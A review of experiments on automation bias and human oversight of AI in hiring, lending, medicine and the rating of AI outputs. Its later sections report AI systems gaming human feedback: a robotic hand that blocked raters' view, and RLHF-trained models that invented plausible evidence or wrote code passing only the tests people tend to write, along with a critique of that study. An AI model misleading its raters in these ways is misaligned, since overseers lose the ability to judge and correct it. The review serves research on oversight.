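*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played the applicants. They each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also each received a loan of 100 points that grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict who would do many sums or repay a lot. A "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and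 nationality, while a "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. The generic AI favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

The 1,411 people who acted as overseers worked in human resources or banking. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or to lend to, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. The researchers randomly assigned 477 overseers to use the generic AI, 474 to use the fair AI and 460 to decide alone. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and used pluses and minuses to show how each characteristic had affected it. The researchers also told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and people with the fair AI that relying on it would prevent this.

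Even when the AI gave its strongest recommendation, the professionals followed it only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, although the researchers had predicted that they would follow it more. Afterwards the two groups rated their AIs as equally fair. People who said they had relied on the AI had followed it no more often than people who said they hadn't, so asking overseers how much they defer would have been a poor way to measure it.

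*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the aversion did not protect applicants, because both publications show choices moving towards the applicants the AI favoured. Professionals without an AI tended to favour women and Germans, and those with the generic AI became less likely to choose Italians. The publications differ on gender. The conference paper reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against women, while the detailed analysis in the full report shows a weaker preference for women overall, with a bias against women appearing among the male professionals.

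A weak influence can do this because it always pushes the same way. Suppose a company fills 100 posts, choosing between one man and one woman for each, and the AI always recommends the man. If recruiters follow it 55 per cent of the time, men get 55 posts and women 45. Women are then hired at about 82 per cent of the rate for men, but nobody looking at a single decision would see anything wrong.

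With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still marked down Italians, because they could override its recommendations and sometimes did so to suit their own preferences. An override can therefore introduce discrimination as well as remove it, and Article 14 of the AI Act gives the overseer the same power in both cases.

The professionals would also have earned more by doing what the AI advised.

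| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: points repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| The same, had they always followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Recruiters: sums done by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| The same, had they always followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without an AI, the professionals' choices were not significantly better than random picks. The AI's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers had too few applicants to set some aside for testing and so trained the AIs on the same people whose results the AIs predicted. The professionals also had little chance to show their skill, because the researchers deliberately gave them the same few facts as the AI. A recruiter could not read a CV, ring a former employer or notice anything the AI had missed.

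In later interviews with thirteen participants, people said they were better than an AI at judging individual circumstances, a skill the task left out. They also said they would put their employer's perspective first rather than challenge its norms, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends continuous monitoring of the decisions people and AI make together.

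### Choosing between equally good candidates

In another hiring experiment, people followed a biased AI almost exactly. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online and not selected for hiring experience. (The Joint Research Centre's number of applicants was also 528, by coincidence.) In each round, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers had tested these four candidates' work histories beforehand to check that they were about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, as an attention check. All the candidates had male names.

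Each participant did one round without AI, then rounds with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated the AI, but copied the moderate bias from three real language models they had used to match CVs to jobs. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

With three places and four good candidates, an attentive participant had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured which group got the extra place. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

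| The AI's recommendations | Chance that White candidates got the extra place |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 90% |
| Moderate bias for the other group | 25% |
| Severe bias for the other group | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, the participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. They followed it slightly less closely when the bias was severe. The often-quoted 90 per cent is the chance that the favoured group got the extra place, not the share of individual recommendations that people accepted.

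The design may help explain why these people followed the AI so much more closely than the European professionals did. Using the AI's advice to choose between equally good candidates is defensible in any one round, and the harm appears only over many rounds. In the European experiment, the professionals could weigh the AI's grades against facts about age, education and income, on which they already had views. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also differed in their participants, screens and kind of advice.

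A low opinion of the AI gave participants little protection from its bias. Those who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI was severely biased towards the other group than when they had no AI. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by about 4 points on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by about 49 when it ran the other way. They may have recognised only the familiar kind of discrimination. Wilson and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory.

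Of 2,300 rounds, the researchers excluded 345 in which the participant chose the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of a mistake in how often the AI had recommended candidates. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the first exclusion removed some rounds in which participants had departed from its advice. The remaining data may therefore make participants look slightly more compliant than they were.

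### Doctors who give up a correct answer

Hiring experiments can show whether a group's choices shift, but their cases rarely have a right answer. Cases in medical experiments often do, so researchers can count how often a wrong recommendation leads someone to abandon a correct judgement.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries sixteen multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They could then change their answer after seeing one from CORA, a language-model assistant that looks up and cites medical texts. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

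Across 736 answers, physicians corrected 110 mistakes and turned 23 right answers into wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, CORA agreed with the physician's right answer, but the physician changed it anyway. The 17 cases are the clearest examples of harmful deference, and the percentage they represent varies greatly with the total used as the denominator.

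| 17 cases as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| All 736 answers | 2% |
| The 521 answers that physicians first got right | 3% |
| The 128 answers that were wrong at the end | 13% |
| The 48 cases in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong | 35% |

The 2 per cent figure measures the overall harm from deference, while the 35 per cent figure measures how well the physicians resisted wrong advice when resistance mattered, which is closer to what Article 14 requires of an overseer. Headlines about automation bias often compare percentages with different denominators as if they measured the same thing.

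The highest figure in this literature comes from Wang and colleagues (2023). As Bauer reports, they had 40 clinicians diagnose ruptured knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI, in a randomised order. The researchers attributed 45.5 per cent of the errors that clinicians made with AI to automation bias. This is a share of errors, not of cases, so a good AI can raise it simply by removing other kinds of error. If an AI cut a clinic's mistakes from 100 to 22, and ten of the remaining mistakes came from deference, the share would be 45.5 per cent even though patients were much better off.

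Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a much lower rate of about 7 per cent. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They counted how often experts overturned a correct first assessment after wrong AI advice. Earlier medical studies that counted the same thing found 6 to 11 per cent. If the 7 per cent is a share of all 560 AI-assisted assessments, it comes to about 39 reversals. Some of those might have happened without AI, because people who estimate a percentage twice, two weeks apart, seldom give the same number.

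Estimates also allow a finer measure than right or wrong. Researchers who study advice often calculate its weight:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a pathologist first says 40 per cent, the AI says 60 and the pathologist settles on 50, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. It is usually sensible to give a good, independent adviser about half the weight, but people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted almost as much as the expert's own. They call this anchoring, but moving halfway towards an accurate system could also be good judgement, and the AI improved the experts' performance overall.

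The experts did half of the images under time pressure. Harmful reversals did not become more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, and the experts relied more on the AI. More experienced experts, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on it less.

The difference between the 7 per cent and 45.5 per cent figures is therefore not strong evidence that pathologists resist bad advice better than clinicians reading knee scans. The medical studies do agree that AI advice makes trained people more accurate on average but also leads them into some mistakes they would not otherwise have made. An earlier meta-analysis cited by Rosbach and colleagues estimated that wrong advice from a clinical system raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

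### People and AI together

Because the AI Act's first aim is to prevent harm, it also matters whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

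Later experiments fit this pattern. The European professionals would have done better by following the AI every time. The dermatologists improved a lot, but the counts from Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent, while the dermatologists who used it were right in 82.6 per cent. If they had always deferred to CORA, they would have corrected 171 mistakes instead of 110 and given up 48 right answers instead of 23, a net gain of 36 correct answers.

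If only accuracy matters, this is an argument against having an overseer. The argument is weaker if some mistakes are more serious than others, since a physician who overrules CORA only on dangerous treatments might lower the average score and still protect patients. It also does not apply to aims that have little to do with average accuracy, such as giving the person affected a real human judgement. The experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled mostly measured who gave the best answers, whereas an overseer under Article 14 is there to catch the occasional harmful output and otherwise leave the system alone.

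### Warnings and responsibility

Article 14(4)(b) relies on making overseers aware of automation bias. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested two notices that a software company or employer could easily put in a manual.

Researchers gave 93 people a dashboard that rated ten applicants for a job, and asked them to choose the best five. Each person did this for two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. The dashboard made three mistakes per job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover the mistakes only by clicking through to the applicants' details.

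One group received basic instructions. A second also read that such systems make errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. A third read that Article 22 of the GDPR required them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Notice of responsibility |
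|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning made people check more on some measures. For the first job they opened nearly twice as many detail pages, and for the second they spent about 32 seconds instead of 15 on transcripts of applicants' chats with a chatbot. They did not choose significantly better applicants, but they thought they had decided better, which suggests that a warning may not make overseers more cautious about their own judgement. The notice of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on the choices.

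The task in the experiment may have been too easy to show an improvement, because people with basic instructions already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants. The experiment was also small, and 90 per cent of the participants were full-time students, mostly of psychology. People who opened more detail pages chose better applicants. Checking may well help, but careful people probably both check more and choose better, so the correlation does not establish that checking improves choices.

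The warning described faults in the system and did not mention automation bias, the human tendency to which the Act refers. A flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues, summarised by Kupfer and colleagues, tested something closer to the Act's remedy. Participants who learned about automation bias and were told to verify the system did better than those who received no such instruction and those who were only prompted to verify. This is some evidence for the remedy, but it comes from a cockpit task more than two decades ago.

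In the same experiment, crews of two were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. This raises doubts about the Act's two-person rule for biometric matches, although the crews worked together and the Act requires separate checks.

In another set of flight simulations, however, people whom the researchers held responsible for their overall performance or for accurate decisions showed less automation bias. Earlier work suggests that performance improves when people have to justify how they reached a decision, but not when they answer only for how it turned out. An employer might therefore improve decisions more by asking a recruiter to record which CVs they opened and why they kept the assistant's ranking than by stating in the contract that the recruiter is responsible for every hire.

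The Joint Research Centre's experiment also, in effect, tested a warning. Its researchers told professionals plainly that relying on the generic AI might make them discriminate, and showed them that it preferred men and Germans. The professionals still followed it as often as they followed the fair AI. They may have doubted the warning, forgotten it by the sixth pair, or cared more about their pay. A provider that put the same warning in its instructions therefore could not assume that recruiters would act on it.

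### Deciding first, explanations and training

An employer could instead have recruiters form their own view before they see the AI's. In a 2021 hiring experiment by Langer and colleagues, people who looked at the applicants before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions, and felt more capable, than people who saw the ranking at the start. But satisfaction is weak evidence of better decisions, because the warned participants in *Check the box!* also felt better about their decisions even though they didn't decide any better.

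The dermatologists all decided on an answer before they saw CORA's, but still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which CORA was wrong. Deciding first evidently does not always stop people from following wrong advice. It may have made them less likely to do so, but Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the advice from the start, so nobody can tell by how much.

For the CV assistant, the main objection is that a recruiter who must judge four hundred applications before seeing the ranking has little use for it. The employer could instead ask for independent judgements on a random sample of twenty. That would not directly protect the other 380 applicants, but the employer would learn how often the recruiter abandons their own view after seeing the ranking, and in which direction, which an ordinary log of approvals cannot show.

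**Explanations.** Article 14 also requires that overseers can interpret the output, and developers often show the reasons for a recommendation to help them do so. CORA's citations had opposite effects depending on whether its answer was right.

| | Physician saw no supporting citation | Physician saw at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept their own answer | 92% | 35% |

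Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, and in 2 of 25 cases when no citation did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign good or bad citations. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that showing more evidence always improves oversight, because a citation helps an overseer only if they can tell whether it supports the claim.

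*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found contradictory results throughout this field. In some experiments, showing people evidence against a recommendation made them think about it longer, while in others it only added to their workload. Descriptions of a system's training data and known weaknesses reduced automation bias in one study and had no effect in others. Some studies found strong automation bias and others little or none, even among experts working with similar degrees of automation.

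The review attributes much of the disagreement to experiments that describe their tasks poorly, strip them of context, or test people who would never do them at work. Experts may show less bias on familiar work. According to the review, people who know a field well depend less on explanations of single recommendations because they can often decide from the raw data, as a pathologist can by looking at the slide. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were professionals, but their careers had not taught them to use a stranger's age and income to predict how much that person would repay in a game. Experience probably helps most when it lets the overseer reach the answer without the AI.

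General training in AI does not seem to be enough to keep flawed advice from harming people's judgement. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They randomly assigned half to receive language-model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and gave the other half correct advice in all six. The physicians given flawed advice scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the others about 85 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

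The researchers assigned the errors at random, so this is strong evidence that the wrong advice caused the lower scores. Every participant had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done even worse, so the experiment does not show that the course was useless. It also does not show how the physicians with flawed advice would have done without any advice.

Practice with a system's actual mistakes looks more promising. In several experiments on industrial process control, people who saw the system make errors during training relied on it less later. A software company could similarly have new recruiters review old applications that the assistant had misjudged. However, people may learn to find the kinds of mistake in the exercise and trust the system elsewhere, or they may become too suspicious of it.

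Wilson and colleagues tried a different kind of preparation by having some participants first take an Implicit Association Test on race and social status. These participants' later choices followed stereotypes less, by about 13 per cent in some comparisons. But none of the direct comparisons between the groups was statistically significant, so the result is at most a reason for further research.

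### What a short task can show about daily work

These experiments are good at establishing causes. When researchers randomly assign the advice each person sees, a difference between the groups must come from the advice or from chance, rather than from differences between the companies that buy each system. When researchers know the right answers, they can also distinguish justified deference from harmful deference. An employer's own records seldom provide enough information to establish causes or make that distinction.

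These experiments are much less reliable for estimating how often something happens at work. In most of them the AI makes mistakes often, because studying rare mistakes would require thousands of cases. Half of the cases that Qazi and colleagues gave one group contained wrong advice. A recruiter using a good assistant might see one serious mistake in a hundred assessments, or fewer, and may pay less attention after seeing many correct ones. In that case, experiments would underestimate automation bias. They could also overestimate it, because a participant who will never meet the applicants has less reason to assess them carefully than a recruiter who must work with whoever gets the job.

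Being in a study also affects how people behave. Kupfer and colleagues point out that participants expect the researchers to evaluate them, which may make everybody feel responsible and so hide the effect of a notice about responsibility. The stakes were also small, since the human resources professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned only about €6 on average. At work, the pressures include managers who want a post filled quickly and colleagues who never override the AI's recommendations. The European interviewees said they would put their company's interests first, and the twelve pairs of applicants could not reproduce that pressure.

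Real overseers can also do things that the participants could not. A recruiter can phone an applicant about a missing certificate, ask a colleague for a second opinion or leave a doubtful case until the next day. But real overseers may have less time per case. At the pace set in *No Thoughts Just AI*, four minutes for five CVs, a recruiter would need more than five hours to review the four hundred applications for the warehouse job, and few employers that buy a screening assistant intend to allow that much time.

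Short tasks also need a substitute for the right answer. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the best employee was whoever could add up the most numbers in five minutes. Employers have no such measure in real hiring. Wilson and colleagues avoided the problem by making the candidates equally good and looking at the pattern over 1,526 rounds. An employer can partly copy this by comparing the people who get through with similar people who do not. A recruiter who sees only one shortlist cannot make this comparison, so someone else would need to make it, with records from many recruiters and the authority to act on the result.

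None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether overseers lose skill over months of relying on a system. They also tested particular systems at particular times. CORA's answers in the dermatology study, for example, came from Llama 4 Scout, an openly available model that stronger ones have since overtaken. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the experiment cannot show whether physicians would catch a larger or smaller share of them.

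## Experiments on people who rate AI outputs

When a recruiter approves a bad shortlist, it harms the applicants for that job. A rater's mistake is one judgement among thousands, and may not affect the model if the other raters judge correctly. Mistakes do more damage when many raters make the same one, because the reward model then learns the mistake as a preference.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues listed ways human feedback can go wrong and sorted them by whether better methods could fix them. They considered carelessness fixable, for example, even though raters paid per item have a reason to hurry. They also thought developers could help raters who see too little. In one case, a robotic hand learned to block the raters' view of an object instead of moving towards it, because the raters saw only flat images and could not tell the difference. But Casper and colleagues called two problems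 fundamental: people judge very difficult work badly even with full information and plenty of time, and they can be misled. They cited an experiment in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in AI summaries. Researchers have since measured several of the listed problems in experiments.

### Checking labels that an AI suggests

To save time, developers often have an AI propose labels for training data and ask people to confirm or correct them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement on 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task.

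The AI's first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, where four of the AI's figures were wrong. They also randomly decided who had to enter the right figure after rejecting one, and who could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth.

People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both wrong and right. Overall accuracy was 68 per cent with the requirement and 66 per cent without it, and there was no difference in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work raised people's threshold for objecting but did not clearly make them worse at telling right from wrong. This is less alarming than the paper's abstract, which mentions only the accepted errors, but it still matters to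 a developer for whom a wrong label in the training data is worse than an unnecessary check. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people should judge the labels and another should correct them, so that people who object don't have to do extra work.

An employer could make the same mistake with the CV assistant by requiring a written reason for every override but none for an approval. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave this way if rejecting an AI's recommendation meant more paperwork, but they did not test this.

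Neither the bonus nor the first three figures had a consistent effect. Participants may already have been trying their best, or the bonus, a small prize for one person in ten, may have been too weak an incentive.

Attitudes to AI, which 1,230 of the participants had reported in a survey a week before the task, were the strongest predictor of accuracy. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This is a weaker reason to hire sceptics than it seems, because they also rejected more correct figures, and they had an advantage in this experiment because more than half of the scored figures were wrong.

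The share of wrong figures can determine which rater is more accurate. In an invented example, a sceptic rejects 75 per cent of wrong figures and 35 per cent of right ones, while an enthusiast rejects 65 and 25 per cent. If four figures in seven are wrong, the sceptic is right 71 per cent of the time and the enthusiast 69 per cent. If only one in twenty is wrong, the sceptic's accuracy drops to 65.5 per cent and the enthusiast's rises to 74.5 per cent. At that lower error rate, sceptics are worth hiring only if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

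The kind of error made a much larger difference than any experimental treatment. The table also shows what would happen if three raters checked each figure and the majority decided, assuming they err independently.

| Error in the AI's figure | One rater accepts it | Majority of three accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 18% | 9% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | 23% | 13% |
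| Number that breaks the definitions in the instructions | 69% | 77% |

Adding raters removes many errors on easy questions but makes errors on hard ones slightly more likely to survive, because most people get the hard questions wrong. Raters who have all seen the same suggestion are also unlikely to err independently. Beck and colleagues point out that developers often judge labels by how much raters agree, which can overstate the labels' quality when the agreement comes from a shared suggestion.

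Automation bias can enter training data in this way. If a person defers to an AI's wrong suggestion, the next model learns from that mistake, even though the developer may consider the confirmed label an independent check on the AI. The experiment doesn't show how many of the accepted errors came from deference, because nobody labelled the tables without suggestions. Many participants probably failed to apply the definitions because emissions accounting is difficult. The better evidence of bias is that acceptance varied with the effort of objecting and with people's opinion of AI, neither of which affects whether a figure is correct.

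### Judging a model that is usually right

A rater who always agrees with a good model can score well without catching any errors, like the recruiter who approves everything unread. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied whether people can do better than always agreeing. They told participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose questions that it answered correctly 75 per cent of the time.

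Their first study had 192 online participants. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own answer, questioned a chatbot freely, and then answered again. Before the conversation, half also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before any help | 55% |
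| After talking to the chatbot | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and talking to the chatbot | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The chatbot helped people a lot, but on average they would have done better by copying the model's answer. The paired arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy. They made people less willing to follow the model, and in an exploratory analysis, people who read them were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

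That result is worth testing again, because developers most need a human on the questions the model gets wrong. It is also easy to miss in an overall score. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so an aid that raised accuracy on those by 16 points and changed nothing else would raise overall accuracy by only four points.

The researchers also read the 72 conversations after which someone gave the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. Looking for contradictions is sensible, but it would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at hiding its errors.

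The second study gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and argument from GPT-4, then spent about twenty minutes researching online without AI. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

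People with the list were right 73 per cent of the time and people without it 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. If everyone used the full twenty minutes, the group did nearly 1,700 hours of research and was no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer unread. The lists were part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested points would help a non-expert. In the first wave of participants, people with the list did slightly worse than those without it, but this disadvantage disappeared in a smaller second wave, when the researchers changed the instructions and paid $15 for each correct answer.

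The research also made participants more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, and the $15 bonus did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, one question asked participants to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and both began with the same words for "At the funeral, I". Someone who looked up those words would find that the AI had explained them correctly and might trust its answer more, even though both options contained them.

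People could have become more confident without searching in a biased way. If seeing an error takes expertise, a fair-minded amateur may find only supporting material. People's confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right, so they did learn something useful. But a developer who relied on their judgements would still get more confident approval of wrong answers than before they did the research.

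Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and were also right 73 per cent of the time. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored only 50 and 58 per cent. With only ten people, not assigned at random, these results cannot show that the AI's answers held the others back, but they are a reason to include such a group in any larger experiment.

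An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging. People talking to a model did better than either the model alone or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues re-examined its data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse. Much of the gain may have come from people following a simple rule of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This rule helps only while people know things that the model doesn't.

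### Debates and critiques

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The paired arguments in the first study were a one-round debate. According to Recchia and colleagues, earlier experiments found that judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser. But the researchers in those experiments had made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it was bound to work badly.

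It is harder for debate to improve on an adviser that argues for its own answer. Kenton and colleagues made this comparison in 2024, with weaker models as judges in place of people. Debate did not consistently help overall, but judges did better with it when the model they were assessing was wrong, as in Recchia and colleagues' first study. In a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, judges did not lose more often as the debating models became more capable. However, the questions stayed equally hard, and a developer would want to use debate on increasingly hard ones. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public experiment in which an aid had helped human judges do better than they did when they saw only a modern frontier model's own answer and argument.

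Models can also help raters by writing critiques of an answer, breaking a task into smaller parts, or generating test cases for a program. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, warn that most studies of these aids did not test them on subtle, misleading errors. A critique that points out a spelling mistake saves the rater time, but raters need more help with errors like those in the last row of the emissions table.

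### Whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing

If raters miss some kinds of error, training on their approval could favour those errors. Lang and colleagues proved that this can happen when raters see only part of a system's work. Wen and colleagues tested for the effect by having people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF.

In one task, which tested reading comprehension, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, so a person reading 250 words a minute could read about a fifth of one in that time. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.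 The researchers had reliable answers for both tasks and paid more for correct judgements.

The researchers used three rewards for training. For reading, they trained one reward model on people's verdicts on answers with arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' replies. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the data set. This reward imitates a hurried rater's feedback, but no person supplied it. It matched people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as closely as those verdicts matched each other (0.63).

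| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RLHF | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The often-quoted increases of 24.1 and 18.3 per cent come from the first and last rows, and are in percentage points. Wen and colleagues call the rate at which raters approve wrong outputs the false positive rate, but signal detection theory calls such an approval a miss. They counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, raters did worse than a coin toss after the model was trained. Training barely improved the model's accuracy on either task.

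Programmers put slightly more effort into judging programs written after RLHF, spending 558 seconds on each against 540 before, and writing slightly more tests. But the programs had become harder to read and better at passing the sort of tests that people write. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the judge tried but only 27 per cent of the full set, against 58 per cent for the program written before. In the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

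Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that much of the evidence may result from major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. A commenter on their post on the forum LessWrong reports that Wen defended the setup as realistic, but the commenter was not persuaded.

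The criticism concerns how the researchers trained the models. If it is right, people still approved wrong outputs more often after this particular training, but the experiment does not show that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. One failed replication does not show that ordinary RLHF is harmless, either. *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a forum version of the critique, accepts that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The direction of the effect therefore has better support than its size, and the 24-point figure is not a reliable estimate for commercial models.

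### Raters who contradict themselves

Some questions put to raters have no answer key, and a rater may have no settled opinion on them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real view on, or changed their answers when the wording changed. They looked for the same behaviour in PRISM and PluriHarms, two public data sets of people's ratings.

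In PRISM, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, another rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. For equivalent requests, 71 per cent of repeat ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17 per cent differed by more than 30. These figures come from only three pairs of requests, which one researcher judged to be equivalent.

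Ghafouri and colleagues offer several explanations for such contradictions. A rater may have no preference about a greeting and pick a number only because one is required. A rater may also have conflicting considerations and weigh them differently on different days. In one example, a chatbot gave a neutral reply when asked whether a musician is a good role model. The same person rated that reply 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Averaging many ratings works better when raters have conflicting considerations than when they have no preference, because their ratings then contain some information about what they care about.

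The headline result is that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random. They then simulated panels of five raters, with a score of 50 as the line between harmful and harmless. Compared with panels from the whole pool, the verdict changed for 17 requests when the panels contained only the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they contained only the less consistent half. Removing inconsistent raters therefore meant dropping half of the pool, and dropping half at random would also change some verdicts near the line.

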